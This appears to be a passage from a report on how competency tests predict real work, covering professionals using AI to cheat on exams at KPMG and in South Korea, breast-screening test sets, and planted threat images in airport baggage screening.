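This comes close to an experiment because the same regulator checked the same firm's work in the same year, with and without advance notice. Assuming none of the seven reviewed audits had such faults, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 60 times if the two groups were equally good. But the banks may have differed, and inspectors may have looked harder after the scandal.

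KPMG now locks its files within two business days of issuing a report, which leaves hardly any time to use a leaked list. The scheme ended in 2017 after colleagues warned a partner of a coming inspection. She became suspicious, and her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. By contrast, nobody reported the shared test answers to the firm's ethics hotline before the investigation began.

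### An AI course with a test that AI answered

In July 2025 a partner at KPMG Australia, who was also a registered company auditor, took a course on AI. The test was open-book, and the course materials recommended downloading a reference manual. The partner uploaded the manual to an AI tool and used the tool to answer a question. The firm lets staff download course materials for a test but not upload them to AI tools. It fined the partner more than A$10,000 in future income. Its chief executive, Andrew Yates, gave these details to the Australian Financial Review, whose report appears in the AI Incident Database's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat* (2026). City AM's *KPMG partner fined for using AI to cheat on internal training* adds that the partner had to retake the test.

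KPMG Australia counted 28 cases of AI use in internal tests between July 2025 and mid-February 2026, all but one involving managers or more junior staff. The firm had begun monitoring its tests for AI use in 2024 and found cases immediately. It then ran a campaign to explain the rules to staff and introduced technology to block AI tools during tests.

The firm's monitoring tools detected the partner's upload in August, the month after the course. The published reports do not explain how the tools work, but they probably record when a work computer connects to an AI service or sends it a file during a test. Investigators need such records because the answers themselves seldom help, as a ticked box looks the same whoever chose it. Finishing very fast is suspicious, but the person may already have known the subject.

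This kind of monitoring can only cover equipment that the firm controls, so it would not detect an AI tool on a private phone. It may not reliably detect AI built into ordinary software, such as a search engine that writes a summary above its results. It can also raise false alarms, such as when someone has an AI tool open for client work while taking a test in another window.

The monitoring seems to miss many cases. KPMG Australia monitors more than 20,000 tests a year, so 28 cases in seven and a half months is about one test in 450. The firm once had a much larger problem with shared answers. Ho, in *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*, reported that the PCAOB fined it $450,000 over this in 2021, and AI CERTs, a company that sells courses on AI, puts the number of people involved at 1,131. The firm employs about 10,000. Its staff may have become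 far more honest since then, and the blocking must have stopped some people from trying. But a chatbot is easier to ask than a colleague and can't report anyone, so use is probably more common than the detected cases suggest.

Outsiders cannot easily follow the trend in cheating. Accounting firms in Australia generally don't have to tell the corporate regulator, ASIC, about cheating unless a professional body has made a disciplinary finding. *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (Accounting Times, 2026) reports that KPMG says it informed ASIC voluntarily, but ASIC said it had received no report before the press wrote about the cases. Individuals are supposed to report themselves to their professional body, as the partner in the article's title did. Self-reports can be unreliable. When KPMG's American firm sent staff a questionnaire in 2018, one partner denied having shared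 answers, though he had received them seven times and sent them three times within eight months.

KPMG Australia promised to check that people report themselves and to give the number of AI cases separately in its annual results. Its August results announcement (KPMG Australia, 2026) did not include that number, although the firm may have published it elsewhere.

### When a machine can search the book

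Open-book tests are based on the assumption that looking something up is a skill. Suppose the question is whether an auditor may put a client's payroll file into a public chatbot. The manual has no entry for payroll files, so the candidate has to realise that the issue is confidentiality, find the chapter on it and apply its rule to the case. Auditors do much the same when they look up an accounting standard at work, and someone who has never understood the subject will often look in the wrong place.

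An AI tool that has the manual can do all of this in a few seconds. The candidate only has to copy the answer, or check it against the manual first if they are conscientious. Colleagues who use the same tool will get nearly the same score, regardless of what they know.

KPMG's rule is meant to preserve the skill by letting candidates consult the manual but not use AI to read it for them. The distinction is reasonable, but it is becoming hard to apply. Searching the manual for the word "confidential" already saves the candidate some work, and software for reading documents increasingly includes tools that answer questions about them. A clearer rule would state what candidates must do unaided, such as deciding which rule applies. Examiners would then need a way to check that they did it. They could ask a few candidates afterwards to explain an answer, much as examiners did in the radiologists'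 old oral exam.

AI agents that can operate a web browser on their own could in principle take an entire course, including the test. None of the published accounting cases involves this, and nobody can say how common it is without figures from employers. An employer that records only completion, as KPMG Netherlands did, would probably not notice.

### One wrong answer in 160

Supervision in an exam hall removes some of these opportunities, but not all. On November 15, 2026, the top scorer in the first round of South Korea's national exam for tax accountants that year confessed to cheating, after earlier denials. He admitted using a miniature camera, a smartphone and generative AI. According to *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to using AI to cheat* (Jung, 2026), he scored 397.5 out of 400, which corresponds to one wrong answer in 160 questions.

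Two days later he apologised as he arrived for police questioning. The Korea Times' *Top scorer of tax accountant exam apologizes for cheating before police questioning* (2026) reported that he did not say whether he had acted alone or how he had prepared the equipment. It is therefore unclear how much of his score came from the AI.

His score helped expose him because it seemed too good to be true, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026). A candidate who used the same method but got an ordinary pass would have attracted much less attention, so examiners cannot infer from one exposed case that such cases are rare. The timing also worried the government, because the national college entrance exam was due later that week. An official said the presidential office took the matter seriously, according to The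 Express Tribune's *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026).

### Ending remote exams

Many professional bodies let candidates take exams at home under remote supervision, especially during the Covid-19 pandemic. Typically, software restricts what the candidate can open on the computer, and a person or program watches through the webcam. But the software covers only that computer, and the webcam shows only part of the room.

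AI CERTs reports that in December 2025 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, an international professional body based in London, announced a return to in-person exams. In an exam hall, the organisers choose the room and computers and can search candidates for hidden devices. The South Korean candidate got a camera and a phone past such supervision, but he needed special equipment and risked being caught by people a few metres away. Someone taking an exam at home needs only a phone to cheat, so far more people will be tempted.

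Exam halls make sense for a licence that someone earns once, but they are too expensive for every short training test, and staff will resent losing half a day to travel for a ten-minute quiz. A firm could instead let everyone take the test at their desks, then call in a random sample for a supervised version with new questions. If KPMG Australia did this after one test in twenty, it would supervise about 1,000 short tests a year. It could compare the two sets of scores to estimate how much outside help was inflating the results, including help that its monitoring had missed. It would have to ensure that the new questions were no harder, a difficulty that Casner and colleagues faced with their student pilots.

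### Should overseers take tests with AI?

The KPMG partner broke the firm's rules by using AI on a test about AI, yet accountants increasingly use such tools in their jobs. AI CERTs points out that firms are testing staff without the AI they use at work. A reasonable objection is that an unaided test measures performance under conditions that will never occur on the job. In Cook and Hatala's terms, this weakens the third step of the argument, from test conditions to real life. An unaided test also cannot measure how well people use AI, such as whether they give it the right documents and ask precise questions. If an employer cannot enforce a ban on AI, those who comply are at a disadvantage.

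However, an overseer is needed mainly when the AI is wrong, and those cases may barely affect a test score. In a hypothetical example, three people take a test of 100 questions, first alone and then with an AI tool that answers 95 correctly.

| Candidate | Score without AI | Score with AI | AI's five errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little and copies every answer | 40% | 95% | 0 |
| Knows the subject but usually trusts the AI | 85% | 96% | 1 |
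| Knows the subject and checks the AI | 85% | 98% | 4 |

The third candidate also changes one correct answer to a wrong one, so the score is 98% rather than 99%. With AI, all three candidates pass easily, and only three points separate the best from the worst. Without AI, the first candidate fails and the other two look identical. Only the last column shows which of them the employer should trust to oversee the tool, though five errors are too few to measure that ability well.

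Examiners therefore need to score skill with a tool separately from the ability to notice when it is wrong. To measure skill, an examiner can give people ordinary tasks with the tool they will have at work and record how quickly and accurately they finish. To measure error detection, the examiner has to include enough wrong AI answers to see how often each person catches them, and also track how often each person flags correct answers as wrong.

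An unaided test of knowledge cannot replace the second measurement because, as the study of default judgments suggests, someone may know a rule and still accept an AI answer that breaks it. The necessary checks can be simple. In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 government report that it had prepared with the help of generative AI. According to HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach*, the report contained an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that did not exist. Anyone who looked up the judgment or the papers would have seen the problem.

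Unaided tests are still useful. An overseer who can't do the work alone has little basis for disagreeing with the machine, and may still have to take over when it fails. Airlines still grade pilots on manual flying for similar reasons, although automation does much of the flying. New staff are a particular worry because they may never have done the task by hand, as Bainbridge feared of later generations of operators. If they take every test with AI, their employer may not discover this until the tool breaks down.

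Using a second AI system to check the first is good practice if overseers have the second system at work and it makes different mistakes, so an examiner should let candidates do it. But two systems can share a mistake, and a candidate who relies on both will miss it. An examiner who allows the second system should therefore include errors that both systems are known to miss, because people will have to find those themselves.

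## Breast-screening test sets compared with readers' real work

Few employers can find out whether a competency check predicts how well people do their jobs, because few have a usable record of job performance. Breast screening is an exception. Screening readers, mostly radiologists and specially trained radiographers, examine breast X-rays (mammograms) of women without symptoms and decide whom to recall for further tests. Only about 7 in 1,000 of these women have cancer, so readers, like the Nevada referee, have to notice a few problems among many sound cases.

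All screening readers in the UK have to take part in PERFORMS, a test scheme that began in 1991 and now releases a set of 60 cases twice a year. The organisers send the images to the reader's own centre, which loads them onto the usual workstation. BREAST, the Australian equivalent, began in 2011. According to *Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022), each BREAST set has 20 women with cancer and 40 without. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, and the other women were still clear two years later. Readers mark any suspicious spot and rate how likely it is to be cancer. Afterwards they see a private summary of their results and can compare each decision with the right answer.

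Neither scheme works like a licensing exam. Australian radiologists earn professional-development points for taking part. In Britain, an unusually low score also goes to the regional quality-assurance office, which may review the reader's practice or suggest training.

The test does separate broad groups of readers. Chen (2016), in *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, reported that 59 newcomers to PERFORMS detected 72% of the cancers in one set, while 726 more experienced readers detected 86%. But the experienced readers had also practised more on PERFORMS, and a difference between groups is weak evidence about any one person.

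### What the screening record contains

England's screening programme keeps a national database of how many cancers each reader finds and how many women each recalls. According to *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, the official English guidance, results from outside test schemes are compared with these records every year.

The programme's "cancer detection rate" is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women. This differs from the detection rate defined earlier, the share of cancers that a reader catches, which cannot be calculated at the time because nobody knows how many cancers there were. A second reader usually checks the same images and catches some of the first reader's misses, but cancers that both miss are found later, if at all.

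Even a complete record of a radiologist's real work depends partly on luck. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) compared test-set results with real-work results for 83 American radiologists. Those with enough cancers to analyse had read an average of only 26 in the three years before the test, and they caught 87% on average. A radiologist who catches 87% of cancers in the long run would catch between about 74% and 100% of a set of 26, 19 times out of 20. So even a perfect test of skill would match such a record only roughly.

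### The English comparisons

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in an abstract from the *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, compared 533 readers' results on the PERFORMS test with three years of their real work. They used the share of recalled women who had cancer, which rises when readers find more cancers and falls when they raise more false alarms. The correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.141. The researchers called this "strong" and concluded that PERFORMS accurately reflects real work.

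The correlation is weak. Kendall's tau is the chance that two randomly chosen readers come in the same order on both measures, minus the chance that they come in opposite orders. A tau of 0.141 means that the reader with the better test result also has the better record about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. With 533 readers, even a correlation this small is unlikely to be an accident.

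A year later, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) used a different test score, the area under the curve (AUC), for 447 readers in *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* AUC is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random normal one. Like d′, it is meant to separate skill from readiness to flag. Its correlation with cancers found per 1,000 women was 0.19, so less than 4% of the variation in cancers found (0.19 squared) was associated with the test score. AUC had no significant relation to how many women a reader recalled.

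Suppose the programme tried to remove its weakest readers by suspending everyone in the bottom tenth on the test. If both measures follow a bell curve, about one in six of those suspended would also be in the bottom tenth for cancers found, compared with one in ten if names were picked at random. More than a third would find more cancers than the average reader.

This slightly understates how well the test predicts real work, because some of the mismatch comes from luck in readers' records. If half the differences between those records were luck, the correlation between test scores and lasting differences in cancers found would be about 0.27, and the one in six would become one in five. But the employer can't correct for luck in the test itself, because a decision about one reader has to use the score that reader actually got.

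### Fewer and harder cancers

Miglioretti and colleagues studied whether the make-up of the test matters. They built five sets of about 110 mammograms, three with 15 cancers and two with 30, and made the cancers harder to see in some sets than in others. They told the radiologists that cancers were more common than in ordinary screening, but not how common.

Across all the sets, the correlation between detection rates in the test and at work was 0.15, which could easily be due to chance. It was 0.46 for the two sets with few, difficult cancers and close to zero for the sets with 30 cancers. Obvious cancers do little to distinguish readers because almost everyone finds them, but the researchers could not readily explain why having fewer cancers should help.

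Part of the pattern may be chance. The correlation of 0.46 has a margin of error from 0.16 to 0.69. The correlation near zero combines contradictory results from two small groups, 0.38 among 11 radiologists and −0.51 among 15. It is hard to believe that radiologists who do better on the second set really miss more cancers at work. The overall result is a good reason to try sets with fewer cancers, but such sets also measure each person less precisely. A reader who catches 70% of cancers could score anywhere from about 47% to 93% on a set with 15 cancers.

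### Predicting who will improve

The highest figure comes from Australia. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 readers in New South Wales for the two years before and the two years after the year of their first BREAST test. The share of cancers a reader caught in the test correlated at 0.688 with the later change in cancers found at work. That share and the share of normal cases correctly passed together accounted for about half the variation in that change.

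This relation is much stronger than the English ones, but it concerns which readers improved rather than which were good. Half the variation remains unexplained, and knowing both scores would reduce the typical error in predicting one reader's change by only a little over a quarter.

The readers who improved had at first found fewer cancers (about 53 per 10,000 women, against 62 for those who got worse), and the two groups roughly swapped places. Luck explains some of this, since readers who have had two unlucky years usually do better in the next two. The readers who improved also flagged more cases in the test. They caught more of the cancers (a median of 92.5% against 85%) but correctly passed only 66.5% of the normal cases, against 83%. The AUC, which allows for differences in how readily readers flag cases, had almost no relation to the change in cancers found (0.071).

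One explanation is that these readers were becoming more willing to recall women, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. Qenam and colleagues did not report how often the 41 readers recalled women. The same team had earlier found that recall rates were lower after readers took test sets, which counts against this explanation for readers as a whole. Changes in equipment could also have affected some readers more than others. In England, the move to digital mammography raised the number of cancers found by 14%, according to another abstract from the 2018 meeting where Chen and Dong presented.

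The table converts the main coefficients into the same terms. For all but the first row, the conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Pairs of readers in the same order, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 533 English readers, share of recalled women with cancer | 0.141 | 57 |
| 447 English readers, AUC and cancers found | 0.19 | 56 |
| American radiologists, detection rate, all sets | 0.15 | 55 |
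| American radiologists, detection rate, few and difficult cancers | 0.46 | 66 |
| 41 Australian readers, test detection rate and later change in cancers found | 0.688 | 75 |

### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

A test could rank readers fairly and still give the wrong idea of how many cancers they miss at work. To check for this, researchers have asked radiologists to read the same mammograms under test conditions and in their normal work.

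In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists each read 276 to 300 mammograms, some of which they had already judged in the clinic and others they had not seen. As a group, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and they differed less from one another in the clinic. A test like this would make readers look worse than they are and exaggerate the differences between them.

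Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, got a different result in Australia. Ten expert readers each reread 200 of their own cases and tended to catch more cancers in the test than they had in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggested that readers in earlier studies had done better in the clinic because they had help there, such as detection software or extra images. But the way Soh and colleagues selected cases probably explains some of the higher detection rate in their test. They chose roughly equal numbers of cancers that each reader had caught and missed, although readers catch most cancers. This set the clinic detection rate at about half, and it would probably have risen on any second reading.

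Their measure of agreement between the two readings, Kendall's W, was between 0.69 and 0.73, which they called moderate or acceptable. With only two readings, a W of 0.5 means no correlation, and 0.73 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.46. Five readers who read the same set twice under identical test conditions were only slightly more consistent, with a W of 0.77, or a correlation of about 0.54. Much of the disagreement between test and clinic therefore comes from the ordinary inconsistency of people judging difficult images.

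Miglioretti and colleagues found almost no difference in detection rates between their test and the original clinical readings of the same films, though the original readers were mostly different radiologists. Together, the three studies do not support a standard correction for test scores.

### Too many cancers and no patients

Two features of the tests could push results in different directions. The first is that a third of the cases in a BREAST set have cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at work. Readers who expect cancer look longer and flag more. In an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, which Miglioretti and colleagues describe, six radiologists missed 30% of 100 cancer cases slipped into their ordinary work, where about 1% of cases were cancers. They missed 12% of the same cases in a test where half the cases were cancers. The two settings also differed in other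 ways. When 14 radiologists read sets of chest images with different shares of abnormal ones, the share made no difference to how well they told abnormal images from normal ones.

The second is that no woman is called back to hospital because of a test answer, so a reader can recall every doubtful case without worrying anyone. *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* reports that five readers in a laboratory study recalled between 18.5% and 34% of cases when they had no limit on recalls, compared with a guideline of 10% for a first screening in Australia. Readers can also become careless because a missed cancer in a test harms nobody. That would lower detection, as in the experiment by Gur and colleagues.

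If every reader reacted to being tested in the same way, their ranking would still be correct, and only their scores would be too high or too low. The test would then be good enough for deciding who should be offered training, but not for setting a pass mark meant to guarantee a given level of safety at work. If some readers become nervous in a test and others become careless, the ranking becomes less accurate too.

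### If the score decided who may practise

People have little reason to game a low-stakes test. A British reader who asks a colleague for the answers gains no pay or rank and loses useful feedback. The same is true of the short, regular questions that many American specialists now answer, although those doctors can lose a certificate over them.

Some indirect evidence suggests that readers take the tests honestly. Lewis and colleagues compared 325 BREAST readings at supervised workshops with 237 that radiologists did at work, with nobody from the scheme present and no time limit. If many radiologists had got help at work, they should have scored higher there, but overall the scores did not differ significantly. The national screening programme's own readers caught a smaller share of the cancers when tested at work (78% against 85%). However, keener or more skilled readers may be more likely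 to attend workshops, which could hide some cheating at work. Thirteen screening readers took tests in both places and had similar detection rates (86% at work and 84% at workshops), but thirteen is too few to settle the matter.

The test sets would be easy to game if a licence depended on the result. Because BREAST gives feedback immediately, the first person to finish a set could tell colleagues which cases had cancer. A reader who normally catches 14 of the 20 cancers would catch 15 or 16, on average, after a tip about five of them, which would be enough to pass if the mark were 75%. A reader who knows that a third of the cases are cancers can also flag the 20 most suspicious ones, which they can't do in their real work.

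A weak reader could also get an average score by copying an AI system's answers. Radiology Business reported that, on 120 PERFORMS cases, an AI system detected 91% of cancers and correctly cleared 77% of the other cases, while 552 human readers averaged 90% and 76%.

Readers may also learn what the examiners want. In October 2021, PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to reduce unnecessary recalls. Chen, James and colleagues (2023) found in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* that 317 readers recalled significantly fewer cases in the ordinary test after this set than in the one before it. This could be real learning, or the readers could have realised that the organisers now disapproved of recalls. The programme could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the same readers also recalled fewer healthy women at work without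 missing more cancers. The second explanation would be more likely if readers' licences depended on the test.

High stakes might also make the scores more accurate in one respect, since readers who now hurry through the set at the end of a shift would take more care. It is plausible but unproven that low stakes help keep scores linked to real work, because none of these studies compares the same test with and without serious consequences. The link is already so weak that high stakes could not weaken it much further.

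A screening programme could test whether high stakes weaken the link between test scores and real work. It would tell a random half of its readers that their scores would count towards their right to practise, and then compare how closely each half's scores matched their later records. The trial would need a great many readers, because even if all 447 in the English study took part and high stakes reduced the correlation from 0.19 to zero, it would fail to detect the difference about half the time.

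## Planted threat images in airport baggage screening

Many airports test their baggage screeners during ordinary work without telling them which bags belong to the test, whereas breast-screening readers know when they are taking one. A screener looks at X-ray images of hand luggage and decides within seconds whether each bag is harmless or needs a search. Real bombs and guns are so rare that a screener's daily record gives almost no idea of whether they would notice one. These airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

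### From stored image to retraining

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how planted threat images were used at a European airport between 2015 and 2019 in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. Screeners changed position at the checkpoint about every 20 minutes and logged in under a personal ID when they sat down at the X-ray screen. The software picked 2.9% of bags at random (1% to 4% is usual) and added a weapon from its image library to each bag's X-ray image. A screener who suspected a weapon pressed a button and learned at once whether it was a plant. If it was, the screener examined the image again without it, in case the bag also held a real weapon. Otherwise, staff inspected the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who misses a plant also gets a message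 after a set time.

The software stores every result. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at nearly 440 US airports. Its security directors must review screeners' scores every month and retrain anyone below a target, which TSA keeps secret, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. At many European airports, screeners who miss the minimum must retrain and then pass a separate image test before returning to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

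Screeners can't cram for this check because it has no set date. By contrast, since 2015 TSA has allowed screeners up to two practice runs at the practical parts of their annual test before the run that counts, so a pass shows what they can do after rehearsal. It is also hard to have someone else take the check, because that person would have to sit at the machine under the screener's ID, in view of the team. Tips from colleagues are of little use when the gun that one screener saw in a rucksack next appears in a different bag. To be ready for a planted image at any moment, a screener has to look carefully at every bag, as the job requires.

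### Recognising the plant instead of the weapon

That argument fails if screeners can tell a planted image from a real weapon. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 planted images from the airport's own machines. At least 12 screeners rated each image for artefacts, meaning visible signs that software had added the weapon. They also rated whether the scene was realistic. A gun on top of a small purse, for example, is unrealistic because a terrorist would not leave it there. The table gives the share of images with an average rating on the unrealistic side of the scale.

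| Problem | All images | Weapon in a bag or case | Weapon among loose items in a tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely position, such as passing through the heel of a shoe | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Odd angle, such as floating above a laptop | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Either artefact | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| Any of these | 34% | 8% | 65% |

Screeners probably notice fewer problems than this at work. The raters had just completed an hour's introduction to artefacts and did not have to hurry. Before being asked about particular faults, they judged only 14% of images to look artificial in general. However, people may respond to artefacts they cannot consciously identify.

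Screeners at this airport caught 88% of planted images on average. If they caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones, so the average would be only slightly too high. A weak screener's score would be inflated more. Someone who caught 60% of the realistic images and all the unrealistic ones would score 74%.

Riz à Porta and colleagues also warned that screeners might start looking for artefacts in the planted images instead of for weapons. They recommended planting more weapon images inside bags, but still some in trays so that screeners have a reason to check the trays. Anyone who plants errors in AI output will likewise have to make them look like the AI's own mistakes, or supervisors might start looking for signs of planting instead of for errors.

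A small library causes a similar problem even when every image is realistic. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries of about 1,000 images. Each library showed about 250 weapons from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The average screener saw 345 planted images every six months, and so would have seen each weapon between one and three times a year, depending on how far the libraries overlapped. Detection rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images.

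The experiment on detection measures by Sterchi and colleagues suggests that familiarity with a weapon can make it much easier to detect. Screeners found 79% of weapons they knew from the airport's training software but only 58% of new ones. The new weapons, which included an Asian combat knife, may also have been harder to recognise. An airport could use its existing records to check for a familiarity effect by comparing how often screeners catch newly added and older images of the same kind of weapon.

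### Flagging more bags

Most airports cannot use planted images of weapons in hand luggage to measure false alarms. At the European airport, the software gave only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those contained a large bottle of liquid or a laptop that the passenger should have taken out. The score is therefore only the detection rate, which a screener can raise by flagging more bags.

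Sterchi and colleagues told 31 screeners to clear a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten hardly changed how often they flagged bags, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The other 21 caught 90% of familiar weapons, up from 79%, and 71% of new weapons, up from 58%. They also flagged 25% of harmless bags, up from 9%, and took an average of 11.2 seconds to clear a harmless bag, up from 6.8.

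More suspicious screeners catch more real weapons too, because they can't tell which images are planted and have to be suspicious of every bag. But their skill with familiar weapons, measured by d<sub>a</sub>, was almost the same under the stricter instructions (2.08) as under the normal ones (2.03). An airport that chooses whom to retrain by detection rate alone may therefore pick a screener who is just as skilled as a colleague but stops fewer passengers. Long queues limit this kind of gaming somewhat, though the whole checkpoint shares the delay while each screener is scored individually.

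If screeners never see the actual luggage, for example because they check suitcases from a separate room, airports can solve the problem by having the software insert a complete stored image of a bag with a weapon in it. Staff can remove unrealistic images beforehand and can also plant images of harmless bags to measure false alarms.

### Why people miss rare weapons

Planted images are also meant to counter the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. One explanation is that people give up searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Another is that they need stronger evidence to decide that an object is a target.

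The effect is hard to remove. Researchers have tried making people wait before they answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they had not looked at, but neither worked. Asking people to pick out the most suspicious object in every image did remove the effect, but at an airport this would mean flagging something in every bag.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find rare ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among lopsided Ls on screens of 12 shapes. In the ordinary task, 25 of the 250 screens contained a T, and the students received no feedback. Each student also did a version with 50 extra screens. After each extra screen, a message told them whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked any T. For half the students,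 all the extra screens contained a T and were scattered among the others. For the rest, the extra screens came in one block, and half of those screens contained a T.

The researchers counted only the ordinary screens, and students caught more Ts on those screens when the task also included the extra screens. The two methods worked about equally well, and false alarms remained below 2.2%. The effect was large by the usual standards (a partial eta squared of 0.25, meaning the extra screens accounted for about a quarter of the relevant variation in detection rates).

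In the second experiment, 160 students searched for two dissimilar targets, a T and an O, each of which appeared on a tenth of the ordinary screens. The researchers varied how many of the 50 planted targets were Ts and how many were Os. The effect size in the table is the average gain in detection divided by how much that gain varied between students.

| Share of plants that matched the target | Effect size for that target |
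|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (could easily be chance) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students who saw only planted Ts therefore became no better at finding Os. The third experiment, which tracked the eye movements of 32 students, suggests why. The students found 75.6% of targets when the researchers added planted ones and 68.0% when they didn't, but they did not inspect more shapes before giving up. They looked first at shapes that resembled the target the researchers had planted most often. By analogy, a screener who sees mostly planted guns might get quicker at finding gun-like shapes but no better at finding explosives.

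The last experiment compared plants with and without feedback among 81 students. With plants, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the target that made up 80% of them. Detection of the other target rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Plants helped even without feedback, so Becker and colleagues concluded that they work mainly by making targets seem more common. Students in the feedback group caught 75.1% of targets overall, compared with 68.0% in the other group. These averages include the ordinary task, in which neither group got feedback, so the groups may have differed in ability, or feedback may have had a lasting effect on students who did the planted version first. The researchers still recommend feedback, partly because students without it missed about 30% of the plants, and plants that go unnoticed can't make targets seem more common.

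It is uncertain how much of this applies to airports. The researchers planted targets on a sixth of the screens in the first experiment and a quarter in the others, compared with 2.9% of bags at the European airport. Real weapons are also far rarer than one bag in ten. The letters had no features in common, but a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might remind screeners to look for weapons in general. Becker and colleagues left that possibility open. They also mention earlier research in which airports with threat image projection had higher detection rates than airports without it. That is encouraging, but the airports that adopted the system may have differed in other ways. If the benefit depends on how closely a real weapon resembles the planted images, it will be smallest for types of weapon missing from the image library.

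### What one month's score is worth

A screener's score depends partly on luck, because some plants are much easier to see than others. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million plants shown to 728 screeners to find out how many a screener must be shown before the luck evens out. They split each screener's results into two random halves and measured how closely the halves agreed, then used this to calculate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

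On average, it took 125 planted images to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The average screener at this airport saw 345 in six months, enough for 0.8 but not 0.9. In one month the same person would see about 58. By the researchers' formula, the reliability would then be only about 0.5, meaning that roughly half the differences between monthly scores would be due to luck.

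Suppose an airport retrains everyone who scores below 80% in a month (an invented figure, since TSA does not publish its target). A screener who catches 85% of planted weapons in the long run would fall below 80% about one month in seven, and would probably be sent for retraining at least once a year. A screener who catches only 75% would pass nearly one month in five. If the airport pooled six months of results, the first screener would fail about once in 200 six-month periods and the second would pass about once in 50. But a weak screener could then keep working for up to six months before the airport acted. The airport could reduce that risk by planting more weapons, which would slow the queue, or by using a low monthly score only as a reason to look more closely at the screener. Anyone who plants errors in AI drafts to test reviewers will face the same choice.

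The scores became less reliable as they rose, because most screeners were approaching 100% and differed less from one another. In the last six months of the study, it took 324 planted images to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% of screeners saw fewer. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports reported no data on planted images in fiscal year 2013. Some new X-ray machines had run for long periods with the planted images switched off because of software problems, and some older machines could not upload results automatically. TSA therefore could not be sure that every screener who needed retraining got it. GAO has since marked its recommendation on the missing data as implemented.

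### Mock weapons carried through the checkpoint

In a covert test, an inspector posing as a passenger tries to get a mock weapon past the checkpoint. The object is physically there, so its X-ray image has no artefacts from digital insertion, and the test also covers body searches and hand searches of bags. Covert tests also counter a bad habit that planted images may encourage. Screeners who see weapons only in planted images may relax when the software shows that a suspicious object was not planted, although they should then be most worried because it could be a real weapon.

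At the European airport, screeners detected 79% of the weapons in 1,184 covert tests of hand luggage, a lower rate than for planted images. Screeners with better scores on planted images also did better in the covert tests. A screener whose score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the weapon, which would raise a detection rate of 79% to about 85%. This is useful evidence that scores on planted images reflect a real skill, but Buser and colleagues used scores from up to six months before and after each covert test, so the result doesn't strictly show that scores predict later performance. An earlier study by other researchers found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another. Covert tests can't replace planted images for judging individuals, because each screener in the comparison had faced only two or three in four years.

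In 2015, undercover teams from the U.S. Department of Homeland Security got weapons or explosives past TSA in 95% of attempts, according to an ABC News report cited by Good Morning America. This figure can't be compared with the European one for X-rays of bags, because the American tests examined the software that interprets body scans as well as the screeners. The official figures are secret, but the department's inspector general, Roth (2016), called them "troubling and disappointing". Roth also told the U.S. House of Representatives that the failures involved technology and procedures as well as human error.

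Later tests by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General again found weaknesses. *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017) reported them at checkpoints, and *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) reported them in the screening of checked bags. A person familiar with the 2017 results told ABC News that they were better than those of 2015, but neither report's public summary gives a detection rate.

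Secrecy can also stop an agency from learning from a test. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding from the latest covert tests to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. TSA had still not responded to the inspector general's report almost five months after its release.

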